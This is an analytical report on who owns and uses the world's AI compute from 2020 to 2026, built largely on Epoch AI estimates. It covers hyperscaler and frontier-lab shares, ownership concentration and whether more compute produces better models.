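Microsoft has turned down some cloud customers to keep capacity for itself. CRN Asia's *Microsoft Q1 earnings* quotes chief executive Satya Nadella as saying that he felt better the day after each refusal, and that the company has to fund its own research and models because they will set it apart in the long run.

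According to Directions on Microsoft (2026), Microsoft said in July 2026 that it had doubled its data center capacity in two years, but gave no new figure for how it splits that capacity between its own products and customers such as OpenAI.

We estimate that OpenAI used at most roughly 60% of Microsoft's running chips at the end of 2025. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100e, of which about 0.25 million were at Oracle's Abilene site, so Microsoft could have supplied at most about 1.5 million. Microsoft had about 2.4 million H100e in service, assuming that 70% of its fleet was running, as at Google and Meta. OpenAI's actual share was lower because CoreWeave and other companies also supplied it.

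### Amazon's largest tenant

Anthropic probably used more than half of Amazon's Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, about 58% by a rough calculation from Epoch AI. That would be about a fifth of all the computing power Amazon owned.

Epoch AI doesn't estimate how Amazon divides the other four-fifths among its remaining cloud customers, products such as the Alexa assistant, and its own AI lab. It presumes that Amazon's and Microsoft's labs use much less compute than Google's and Meta's, because their models seem less advanced. This inference is weak because a lab can use a lot of compute and still fall behind. Epoch AI acknowledges that both labs could have a lot of compute, given the size of their parent companies.

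### The frontier developers' combined share

The five frontier developers together used less than half of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Its later estimates for each developer support that conclusion.

| Developer | H100e at the end of 2024 | H100e at the end of 2025 | Share of 16 million running at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.39 million | 1.74 million | 11% |
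| Google DeepMind | 0.42 million | 1.58 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 0.21 million | 1.19 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.25 million | 1.00 million | 6% |
| xAI | 0.20 million | 0.64 million | 4% |
| **Total** | **1.47 million** | **6.14 million** | **38%** |

The rest goes to many others, including smaller AI developers, companies that run freely available models, recommendation systems, and AI for images, video, biology and robotics.

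The combined share depends partly on whether the chips a cloud company uses to serve a developer's models to its own customers count as the developer's compute. For example, when a bank uses an OpenAI model through Microsoft's Azure, the model runs on Microsoft's chips. Those chips could be counted as OpenAI's because they run its models, but OpenAI doesn't control them and can't use them to train its next model. The case for counting them was stronger before April 2026, when the two companies renegotiated their agreement and OpenAI lost its share of the revenue from these customers.

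Epoch AI's figure for Anthropic includes the compute that cloud companies use to run Anthropic's models for their own customers, but its figure for OpenAI leaves out the equivalent. Epoch AI estimates Anthropic's portion from the $360 million that cloud companies kept from these sales in 2025, which it takes to be 20–40% of what the customers paid. That puts the customers' spending at roughly $1 billion, up to a quarter of Anthropic's revenue from running models. Most of Anthropic's compute went to research and training, so these customers used only about 10% of the total.

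Leaving out that 10% would lower the five developers' combined share by less than one percentage point. Adding the chips that Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models would change the share more, because they could equal as much as 25% of OpenAI's own compute, or about 0.4 million H100e.

The deployment lag has a larger effect. A longer lag reduces the estimates for Google's and Meta's labs, but it reduces the world total by more.

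| Lag between a chip's sale and use | Share without Microsoft's chips running OpenAI models | Share with them |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 38% | 41% |
| Two quarters | 47% | 51% |

The share exceeds half only with both the longer lag and the broader definition. It could be higher if Epoch AI has underestimated DeepMind and Meta's lab, but with a one-quarter lag it would stay just under half even if both were at the top of their intervals.

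### Is the share rising?

The five developers' share of the H100e running worldwide rose from roughly 30% at the end of 2024 (about 1.5 million of some 5 million) to 38% a year later. The size of the increase is uncertain because Epoch AI had even less evidence for 2024 on how Google and Meta divided their fleets.

Epoch AI expects OpenAI and Anthropic to drive further increases. In its example, the two start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their compute each year, while the world total triples. Their share would double in about two and a half years and reach about 80% within five.

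So far, 2026 looks slower than that. If chip sales have grown as expected, about 42 million H100e will be running worldwide at the end of the year. Rough projections of about 5 million for OpenAI and 3.6–3.9 million for Anthropic would give the two companies about 21% of the total, up from 18% a year earlier.

Forecasts that Epoch AI cited in May imply a much faster rise, to 5–6 gigawatts for each company by the end of 2026. At about 1,100 H100e per megawatt, which is between the rates for a 2025 Nvidia fleet and an all-Blackwell fleet, the two companies would together have 11–13 million H100e, or 26–31% of the world's running compute.

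Once frontier developers use most of the world's chips, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's total. Epoch AI calculates that quadrupling their compute every year would then require the industry's capex to more than double annually, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It thinks that would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

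## How have companies' shares shifted since 2020?

The five hyperscalers owned 63% of the world's AI compute in the first quarter of 2024 and 71% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Google gained the most. No comparable figures exist for 2020 and 2021, and estimates of each company's share in 2022 and 2023 rely heavily on data from later years.

### 2020 and 2021: a few large machines

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) compiles public data on about 500 AI supercomputers. Companies owned less than 40% of the dataset's computing power in 2019 and about 80% in 2025. Governments and universities owned most of the rest.

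In June 2020 the leading machine was Summit, at the US government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Its 27,648 Nvidia V100s were equal to about 3,500 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic. Public machines still led in June 2023, but by June 2024 Meta's cluster of 24,576 H100s was first.

Companies probably owned a larger share than the dataset shows, because governments publish more about their machines. Pilz and colleagues estimate that their dataset covers 10–20% of all AI supercomputer capacity, including about half of Meta's and none of Apple's. Because coverage is so uneven and Google says little about where it installs TPUs, they don't calculate shares for individual companies.

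The companies' own announcements are too patchy to fill the gap. Meta had a research cluster with 22,000 V100s, about four-fifths the size of Summit. Microsoft announced in May 2020 that it had built a machine with 10,000 GPUs for OpenAI. In May 2021 Google presented its TPU v4 in groups of 4,096 chips, each group equal to nearly 600 H100e, but didn't say how many groups it had. Google may already have owned the most AI compute, since it had been using TPUs for years, but these figures aren't enough to confirm it.

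### 2022 and 2023: the rush for H100s

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 215,000 A100s and 6,000 H100s in the third quarter of 2022. Together they equal about 74,000 H100 equivalents, roughly what the world's chipmakers sold every two days in 2025.

ChatGPT came out that November, and demand soon surged. Nvidia's data-center revenue jumped from $4.3 billion in the quarter ending April 2023 to $10.3 billion the next quarter, and reached $18.4 billion in the quarter ending January 2024. According to Epoch AI, the computing power sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown 2.5 times a year since.

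It's unclear who bought the most H100s in that rush. Counts from the time put Microsoft and Meta at about 150,000 each for 2023, and Amazon, Google and Oracle at about 50,000 each. Epoch AI's current model shows Microsoft with about twice as many Nvidia chips as Meta, but only because it applies analysts' 2024 estimates to 2023. Epoch AI warns in its *FAQ* that most hyperscalers' shares of Nvidia's chips before 2024, and Oracle's before 2025, are very uncertain.

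#### The first tallies

Epoch AI's first ownership estimate covered January 2022 to mid-2024. It took Nvidia's $111 billion of data-center revenue, subtracted networking revenue and divided the rest by rough chip prices. For simplicity, it treated every Nvidia chip sold in 2022 as an A100 and every later one as an H100. The result was about 3 million H100e, which Epoch AI allocated among customers based on their reported shares of Nvidia's revenue.

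Epoch AI's inputs for TPUs included a SemiAnalysis report that Google's chips drew over 1 gigawatt. Epoch AI converted this to the equivalent of about 650,000 H100s by assuming the whole fleet was as efficient as the TPU v4.

Epoch AI compared chips in 16-bit arithmetic at the time and now uses 8-bit. An H100 is twice as fast in 8-bit, but a TPU v4 is no faster, so the change lowers a TPU v4's value from about 0.28 to 0.14 H100e. The same calculation would give only about 325,000 H100e in today's unit. The change of unit may explain part of the early overestimate of Google's fleet, though newer TPUs such as the v5e have the same value in both units.

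An independent tally posted online in late 2024 made the opposite mistake for two other companies.

| Company | Tally for the end of 2024 | Implied by Epoch AI's current estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 1–1.5 million H100e | 1.2–1.4 million H100e |
| Microsoft | 0.75–0.9 million | about 1.3 million |
| Meta | 0.6 million | about 0.83 million |

The tally used Meta's target of 600,000 H100e as Meta's actual total, and the estimate for Microsoft was set 25% to 50% higher, so any error in Meta's figure carried over to Microsoft's. The tally also relied on an estimate of Nvidia's revenue that put Microsoft only slightly ahead of Meta, while the estimates Epoch AI uses put Microsoft far ahead. The figure for Google was about right, although it came from a very rough method based on the assumption that Google spent twice as much on TPUs as on GPUs and got the same performance per dollar from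 both.

### 2024 and 2025: Google pulls ahead

The table gives rough shares for the end of 2024, calculated from Epoch AI's estimates of each company's Nvidia purchases and other chips. The world total was then about 7 million H100e.

| Owner | End of 2024 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 17–20% | 25% |
| Microsoft | about 18% | 17% |
| Amazon | 10–12% | 13% |
| Meta | about 12% | 11% |
| Oracle | about 4% | 5% |
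| CoreWeave | about 4% | 4% |
| xAI | 1–3% | 3% |

Google made the only large gain, mainly by switching to the much faster v6e TPU. Microsoft's fleet grew more than two and a half times in 2025, but its share slipped because the world total almost tripled. The changes of about one percentage point for Microsoft, Meta and Oracle are too small to be sure of.

Oracle's capex more than tripled in 2025, but its share of the world's chips rose less dramatically because Google and Amazon were also adding large numbers of their own chips.

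xAI had no large data center of its own until 2024. That September its Colossus 1 site overtook Google's campus in Papillion, Nebraska, to become the largest known AI data center, according to Epoch AI. xAI then owned only about 2% of the world's compute.

#### The fall in China's share

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies' share of official purchases has fallen to just over 5%. They probably bought 10–20% of Nvidia's A100s before the United States first restricted exports in 2022. Restrictions on Nvidia's H20, a slower chip designed for China, interrupted official sales again in 2025, and Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing power.

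The fall in Chinese companies' share may be smaller than it appears. Including smuggled chips, they had 7–14% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, a range that overlaps with their earlier share of A100s.

Data on where computing power is located are inconclusive. China's share of the computing power in Pilz and colleagues' dataset rose from about 20% in 2019 to 40% at the start of 2022, then fell to 15% by March 2025. They aren't sure whether the peak was real, because one large machine can change the shares in such a small sample.

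#### How much of the change comes from the data?

Epoch AI's TPU records start in 2023, apart from an incomplete entry for late 2022. A chart that began in 2022 would show Google's share jump as TPUs entered the data, even if Google had bought no more chips than before. Epoch AI therefore starts its series for the hyperscalers in 2024, by which point its data cover a full year of TPU purchases.

Later corrections also changed the figures:

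| Correction | Effect on the hyperscalers' share at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| Faster switch to new TPUs, January 2026 | up about 1.5 points |
| Fewer Trainium2s, March 2026 | down about 1 point |
| Oracle's chips no longer counted twice, April 2026 | up about 3 points |

These rough calculations each undo one correction to the current totals. No single correction is large enough to explain the eight-point rise. Epoch AI's original version of the series also rose, from about 60% to two-thirds.

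Google's gain is less certain because the estimate depends on how quickly Broadcom switched from the TPU v5e to the v6e. Undoing the January correction would lower Google's share at the end of 2025 from 25% to about 21%. It would also lower Google's 2024 share, so Google would probably still have gained share.

### 2026: has the trend reversed?

Sales to neoclouds and AI developers have probably stopped the hyperscalers' share from rising and may have begun to lower it. Epoch AI's ownership figures end in December 2025, so the evidence for 2026 comes from chipmakers' sales and other companies' data centers.

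The hyperscalers took roughly 75% of the computing power sold in 2025. Their share of the total stock will fall only if they take less than 71% of new sales. Two changes point that way:

- In the quarter ending April 2026, hyperscalers accounted for 50% of Nvidia's data-center revenue, down from 55% in the previous fiscal year. This uses Nvidia's original categories, which count the buyer that is probably SpaceX outside the hyperscale group. Nvidia supplies about two-thirds of the world's compute, so a five-point drop would reduce the hyperscalers' take of new sales by about three points.
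- Broadcom plans to deliver 1 gigawatt of TPUs for Anthropic in 2026. These would be about 1.4 million H100e, or 4% of expected world sales, that Google would previously have bought.

Together these would leave the hyperscalers with about 68% of new compute, and their share of the stock would fall from 71% to about 69% by the end of 2026, a change well within the margin of error. If TPUs and Trainiums made up a larger part of world sales than in 2025, the share might not fall at all.

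CoreWeave's and xAI's compute has grown somewhat faster than the world's total. CoreWeave's share of running compute rose slightly between the end of 2025 and the end of September 2026, but remained about 5%. xAI's share rose from about 3.5% to 4.5% by the end of November. These gains are too small to end the hyperscalers' majority.

Government-backed projects, most of which companies own, are harder to follow, because Nvidia's new categories combine them with neoclouds and ordinary businesses.

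Bogaart and colleagues report that the hyperscalers also increased their capex, from $140.6 billion in the fourth quarter of 2025 to $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, almost exactly what Epoch AI had projected. A sharp reversal in companies' shares would require other buyers' spending to grow considerably faster than the hyperscalers'.

### How concentrated is ownership?

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which adds up the squares of companies' percentage shares. It ranges from near zero, when there are many tiny companies, to 10,000 for a monopoly. For the end of 2025:

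25² + 17² + 13² + 11² + 5² + 4² + 3² = 1,254

The sum has one term each for Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Oracle, CoreWeave and xAI. Google's term makes up half of the total. The calculation leaves out about a fifth of the world's compute, which belongs to Chinese companies and many smaller owners. Counting all Chinese companies as one owner would add only about 30 points.

The same calculation for the end of 2024 gives roughly 900 to 1,050, so ownership became more concentrated in 2025, mainly because of Google.

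The 2023 merger guidelines of the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission classify a market as highly concentrated if its index is above 1,800. The Justice Department describes markets between 1,000 and 1,800 as moderately concentrated. An index of 1,250 would have counted as unconcentrated under the 2010 guidelines, which set the threshold for moderate concentration at 1,500.

The guidelines also consider how much a merger would raise the index. The increase is twice the product of the two companies' shares. If Microsoft bought CoreWeave, the index would rise by 2 × 17 × 4 = 136 points, to about 1,390. If Google and Microsoft merged, it would rise by 850 points, to about 2,100. The agencies would presume that the second merger harmed competition, because it would take the index above 1,800 and raise it by more than 100 points.

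This comparison is only a guide, because regulators apply the index to markets in which companies compete for customers, while Google and Meta keep much of their compute for their own use. The index for rented AI chips alone could be quite different.

#### Concentration by user

Compute is less concentrated among the companies that use it than among those that own it. The five frontier developers' shares of running compute at the end of 2025 were 11%, 10%, 7%, 6% and 4%, which together add only about 320 points to the concentration index.

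That figure counts Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab separately from the rest of their companies. Counting all the compute Google and Meta used themselves, including for advertising and recommendations, gives Google a share of about 14% and Meta 11%. The five companies would then contribute about 530 points.

The other half of the world's compute had many users, including Microsoft's and Amazon's own products, and their shares are unknown. If none of these users had more than 5%, they could add at most about 260 points, bringing the total to just under 800. The index by user would then be less than two-thirds of the index by owner, because cloud companies divide their fleets among many customers.

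### Will OpenAI and Anthropic use most of the world's compute by 2028?

Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, predicted in an August 2026 interview that Anthropic and OpenAI would control most of the world's usable computing power toward the end of 2028 (Dwarkesh Podcast, *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*). His prediction is about who uses the chips, so hyperscalers could still own most of them. He also includes in the two developers' total the chips that Amazon uses to run Anthropic's models for Amazon's customers.

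Patel says compute costs about $10–15 million per megawatt, while Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million per megawatt from running its models. He argues that a company earning that much more than its compute costs can outbid others for chips, then spend the profit on training better models. Companies with weaker models may do better by renting out their chips, as SpaceX has done, than by using them.

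He gave these figures for new compute:

| Year | New capacity worldwide | Share going to OpenAI and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 30 gigawatts | about 30% |
| 2027 | 50 gigawatts | 40–50% |
| 2028 | roughly 70 gigawatts | still rising |

The forecast depends on the last row. Two companies can't have more than half of the total compute if they have never taken more than half of the new compute. Suppose the world had 20 gigawatts at the start of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic used 18% of it, and they take 45% of new capacity in 2027. To have half of the total by the end of 2028, they would need about 71% of the capacity added in 2028.

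Better chips lower this requirement because the newest gigawatts provide the most computing power. Pilz and colleagues found that the energy efficiency of leading AI supercomputers improved by a factor of 1.34 each year. At that rate, the two companies would need about 61% of the new capacity in 2028. Patel expects larger improvements, which would bring the figure closer to half but never below it.

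Patel himself doubts that they could buy the 70–80% of new compute they would need to reach a combined 100 gigawatts. He thinks they would have to pay $25–50 million per megawatt, because anyone can make money at today's prices by running freely available models. Google, Meta and Amazon might also refuse to sell so much.

He sees safety concerns and regulation as another obstacle. If developers can't release their best models, they earn less per megawatt and lose their advantage in bidding for chips. At the time of the interview, OpenAI was holding back its Astra model, which it has since released.

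#### The case for a slower shift

In Epoch AI's example, the two developers' compute quadruples each year while the world's triples, so their share would pass half of the total in about 3.2 years, during 2029. The example isn't a forecast, but its date differs from Patel's prediction by only about a year. In both, the two companies' compute grows faster than the rest of the industry's, though at different rates.

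OpenAI's plans seem to fit the slower path better. The company has forecast internally that it will have "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, and Epoch AI uses 12 as an example. Patel's figures imply that OpenAI and Anthropic will together have about 35 gigawatts at the end of that year. If OpenAI had 12, Anthropic would need 23, more than 16 times the 1.4 gigawatts it had at the end of 2025.

Known financing covers only part of what they would need. Half of the world's capacity would be 85 gigawatts by Patel's figures, and the Broadcom financing program that CRN describes covers just over 20. Other suppliers would have to provide the rest, about three times what the program covers.

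Recent spending fits Patel's view better. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Both companies' spending is growing faster than the amount of computing power sold worldwide, so their share should rise, though higher rental prices have absorbed some of the extra spending.

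## Does more compute put a company ahead in AI?

Owning the most AI chips doesn't give a company the best model. Google owns the most, but the two highest-scoring models on Epoch AI's general index come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which own almost none. Developers' ranks match the compute they use somewhat better than the chips they own, but five developers are too few to show a reliable link. The best evidence, which comes from individual models, shows that more training compute usually makes a model better, though improved methods seem to account for at least as much of the recent progress.

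### Which company has the best model?

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) combines scores from many benchmarks, giving more weight to the most informative ones. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch AI found that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a 5-point lead equals about four months of progress.

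Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, beating the 169 of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, as Bogaart and colleagues reported. OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra has since joined Fable 5.2 in the top two, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

| Company | H100e owned, end of 2025 | H100e used by its AI lab, end of 2025 | Published ECI score in 2026 | Model rank |
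|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | almost none | 1.19 million | 174 (Claude Fable 5.2, November) | 1 |
| OpenAI | almost none | 1.74 million | 169 (GPT-6 Astra, October) | 2 |
| Google | about 5 million | 1.58 million | 166 (Gemini 4 Argon, October) | 3 |
| xAI | about 0.55 million | 0.62–0.64 million | not given | 4 |
| Meta | about 2.3 million | 1.00 million | 154 (Muse Spark, April) | 5 |
| Microsoft | about 3.4 million | unknown | not given | 6–7 |
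| Amazon | about 2.5 million | unknown | not given | 6–7 |

Google's score comes from Mantell and Stewart's October issue of *The Epoch Brief* (2026), and Meta's from Tech Jack Solutions' *Meta MuseSpark Earns Independent Epoch AI Validation, Outranking GPT-5.2 on Reasoning*. xAI's place is based on a different index, reported in Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026), on which its Grok 4.5 scored 54 in July and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 scored 51. Microsoft and Amazon share last place on the assumption that their own models are weaker than the others. The range for xAI's compute reflects two slightly different estimates by Epoch AI.

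Which model ranks first depends on the test. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon came first on Artificial Analysis' revised index in late October (Linford, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon Tops an AI Ranking With 60% Hidden Tests*). A month later, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra first on their own benchmark of professional work in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*. Lee found GPT-6 Astra ahead in math and Claude Fable 5.1 ahead in software in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

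The ranking also covers only publicly available models. Anthropic scored an unreleased model from November at 186.3 on its own version of the ECI, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). OpenAI has a stronger unreleased model too, but Anthropic didn't have an ECI score for it.

### How well do the rankings match?

Among the seven companies in the table, those that own more compute tend to have worse models. The rank correlation between compute owned and model quality is about −0.6, on a scale from 1 (both orderings are the same) to −1 (one is the reverse of the other).

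That result comes entirely from Anthropic and OpenAI, which rent their chips. Among the five companies that own large fleets, the correlation is about 0.05, or practically none. Google has the most chips and the best model in this group, but xAI has the fewest chips and the second-best model.

For compute used, the comparison covers five developers. Anthropic is third in compute and first in models, and each of the others is one place off:

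1 − 6 × (4 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1) ÷ (5 × (5² − 1)) = 0.6

This is a moderate positive correlation, but chance could easily produce it. Of the 120 possible orders of five companies, 21 (about one in six) give a correlation of 0.6 or more. A correlation would have to be at least 0.9 to have less than a one in twenty chance of arising at random.

Small changes in the data also change the correlation. If Google DeepMind used slightly more compute than OpenAI, which Epoch AI's intervals allow, the correlation drops to 0.5. If DeepMind's compute was at the bottom of its interval, the correlation rises to 0.8. It would also be 0.8 if GPT-6.2 Astra had overtaken Fable 5.2.

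The lead changes much faster than companies' chip fleets do. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the ECI for about a year after March 2023, but Epoch AI found that the next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro led for about two weeks in spring 2025 before OpenAI released o3. When the top models are this close, the leader in any month may be the company that released a model most recently.

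### Companies that don't fit the pattern

#### Anthropic, Meta and xAI

At the end of 2024, Anthropic, Meta's AI lab and xAI had similar amounts of compute, between 0.20 and 0.25 million H100e each by Epoch AI's estimates. Two years later, Anthropic has the top-scoring model, and xAI rents a large part of its fleet to Anthropic. Something other than their starting compute must explain the difference, though the 2024 estimates are rough.

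Anthropic had only 68% as much compute as OpenAI at the end of 2025. It has added capacity quickly since then, so it may have had nearly as much as OpenAI when it developed Fable 5.2. Another possible explanation is that Anthropic has automated more of its research. In its stock market prospectus, the company said it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. The threshold requires progress to be twice as fast as its best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and the speedup must plausibly come from AI doing research, not from faster growth in compute.

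The evaluation group METR investigated Anthropic's progress. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concludes from METR's report that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the investigation. Even if Cotra is right, compute still matters, because AI systems that do research run on chips.

Meta's AI lab had about 84% as much compute as Anthropic at the end of 2025, but its models were weaker. Muse Spark scored 154 on the ECI in April, about 4 points below OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out the same month. One likely reason is that Meta only made frontier AI a priority in late 2025, so its researchers had had little time to use the chips. Meta may also have improved since its last ECI score. On Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a test of tax work, Meta's newer Muse Wonder 1.0 passed 6% of attempts, compared with 4.8% for GPT-6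 Astra and 10.8% for Anthropic's best model.

#### Microsoft and Amazon

Microsoft and Amazon own the second- and third-largest fleets but don't have a leading model of their own. They rent many of their chips to OpenAI and Anthropic, which use them for the leading models. A cloud company can therefore earn back the cost of its chips without building a better model itself.

Neither company shows that a lab can fail despite having plenty of compute, because their own labs may get few of the chips.

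#### Chinese developers

Chinese developers have come close to the frontier, although only about 10% of the world's AI compute is in China. In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 57 on Artificial Analysis' index, behind only the best models from OpenAI and one other developer, and ahead of xAI's Grok 4.5.

Many of the strongest open-weight models, which anyone can download, are Chinese. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points since January 2026. This implies that the frontier was rising by about 2 points a month, faster than the long-term trend. At that rate, a 5-point lead in 2026 may be worth less than three months.

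The true gap could be larger, because Epoch AI has some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them more aggressively for benchmarks. In cybersecurity, Mantell and Stewart reported a lag of six to seven months. Catching up also takes fewer resources than leading, because followers can use methods that others have already developed. Chinese models therefore show that a company can stay close behind with limited compute, but not that it could take the lead.

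### Does more training compute make a better model?

Comparing models instead of companies gives researchers hundreds of cases to work with. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They estimated each model's training compute from its number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and the amount of text it was trained on:

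training compute = 6 × parameters × tokens

They then used regression, a statistical method for separating the effects of several factors, to explain the models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. If *y* is the score, corrected for guessing, the equation is:

ln(*y* ÷ (1 − *y*)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + model

The period term captures improvements that all developers shared, such as published methods. The developer term captures a company's lasting advantage, its "secret sauce". The model term is whatever the other factors don't explain. Ten times more training compute adds 0.79 to the left side of the equation, enough to raise a score from 50% to about 69%.

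Across all the models, training compute explained 32% of the differences in scores, the developer explained 14%, and shared progress explained less. Factors specific to individual models accounted for 47%. Among major developers alone, compute explained 45% of the differences.

The regression can also give each advantage as a multiple of compute. Shared progress added 0.69 to the left side between the first period and the last. Dividing that by 0.79 and raising 10 to the result gives about 7.5, so a model from early 2023 needed about 7.5 times as much compute to match one from late 2024.

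Differences between companies were sometimes larger. By this measure, Microsoft used compute about 60 times as efficiently as small developers did, while DeepSeek used it only 2.3 times as efficiently. A high figure means that a company gets good scores from relatively little compute, which is easier to do with small models, so a company with a high figure doesn't necessarily have the best model. The figures for OpenAI and Anthropic are about 10 and 9 times, but they are too uncertain to show that either company was more efficient than a small developer, or which of the two was more efficient.

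Efficiency also varied widely within companies. After accounting for developer and release date, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would have needed 41 times as much compute to match one at the 90th percentile.

#### How much did compute contribute at the frontier?

Mertens and colleagues conclude that compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier. They compare the best model in the first period of their data, Meta's Llama 2 70B, which scored 30%, with the best in the last period, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which scored 85%. They divide the gain as follows.

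| Source of the gain | Contribution in the regression's units |
|---|---|
| More training compute | +2.9 |
| Shared progress in methods | +0.7 |
| OpenAI's efficiency compared with Meta's | +0.3 |
| Differences specific to the two models | −1.3 |
| **Total** | **+2.5** |

The small discrepancy in the total is due to rounding.

We think this comparison overstates the role of compute, because Llama 2 wasn't the leading model of its time. GPT-4 had been out since March 2023. GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 2, and part of that gap comes from comparing a company that was behind with one that was ahead.

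Epoch AI estimates that compute for frontier training runs grows by a factor of only four to five a year, which would be a 10- to 14-fold increase over the roughly 1.6 years between the study's first and last periods. Under the same regression, compute's contribution would then be 0.8 to 0.9, only slightly more than the 0.7 from shared progress. That would mean better methods and more compute contributed about equally.

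The study's 7.5-fold gain works out to about 3.5 times a year, which fits other estimates of how fast methods improve. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates that range from just under 3 to 4 times a year.

The compute figures for closed models are another weakness. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4.5's training compute, so the study uses an outside estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ operations. If that estimate is ten times too high, compute's contribution falls from 2.9 to 2.1, still the largest in the table. Mertens and colleagues also repeated their analysis without the 16 models whose compute came from this outside source, and compute remained the main driver at the frontier.

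The study leaves out reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, because it has no data on how much compute they use to do this. With the ten excluded models added, training compute accounted for less of the progress at the frontier, though it was still the largest factor. Nearly all recent frontier models are reasoning models, so the study's results may not apply to them.

### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

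On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published data on the company's models since 2023 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He was responding to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that AI companies set common limits based on pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it predicts.

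Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ operations in training, and that many used considerably less. He credited algorithmic progress with most of the growth in capabilities in recent years, and said a company could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ operations in any training run. He also called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for success.

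A run of 10²⁶ operations needs only a small part of a frontier developer's fleet. If an H100 achieves 30% of its peak 8-bit speed, the calculation is:

- Operations per second per chip: 1,979 trillion × 0.3 = about 594 trillion
- Chip-days needed: 10²⁶ ÷ 594 trillion ÷ 86,400 = about 1.95 million
- Chips needed for a 90-day run: about 22,000

That is less than 2% of the compute Anthropic had at the end of 2025, or less than 4% if it trained in slower 16-bit arithmetic. Every company in the first table has enough chips for such a run, so the size of the final training run can't explain why Anthropic is ahead of Meta.

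The statement may not cover Anthropic's best models. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, notes that the figures include reinforcement learning, but Vladimir Nesov argues in a reply that "most" could exclude the largest models, such as Fable, which may have used more. His example is 3 × 10²⁶ operations in 16-bit arithmetic for the first Fable 5. An H100 does 16-bit arithmetic at half its 8-bit speed, so that run would have needed about 130,000 H100s for 90 days. That is only about a ninth of Anthropic's compute at the end of 2025.

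Kaplan's data also show why pretraining is an incomplete measure. 机器之心 reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a clearly better pretraining loss than o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's version of the ECI, against 149 for o3. Three versions of Claude Sonnet with almost identical losses scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5. Most of those gains came after pretraining, especially from reinforcement learning. Training after pretraining also takes compute, so the gains don't show that methods improved without it.

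Kaplan had a reason to stress the limits of compute as a measure. California's and New York's AI safety laws apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for lowering the threshold to 10²⁵. Disclosing that strong models fall below the current threshold supports its case. Anthropic hasn't published the compute used for each model, so outsiders can't test Kaplan's claim about algorithmic progress.

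### Does compute produce better models, or do better models attract compute?

One argument that compute puts a company ahead is that more chips let it test more ideas and serve a successful model to more customers. OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 for research and training and the other half to serve users, according to Epoch AI. In 2024, most of its research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs.

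If those experiments produce better methods, the effects of compute and algorithmic progress become hard to separate. A regression would count a new training technique as algorithmic progress even if a company needed thousands of chips to discover it. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many techniques also work better at larger scales. In his invented example, a change in a model's design improves efficiency by only 10% in a small training run but fourfold in one 100,000 times larger. A company with few chips might test such an idea, see little benefit and abandon it.

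In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that AI companies shift chips from improving capabilities to serving customers and safety research. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. This forecast assumes that research compute matters, so it isn't evidence that it does.

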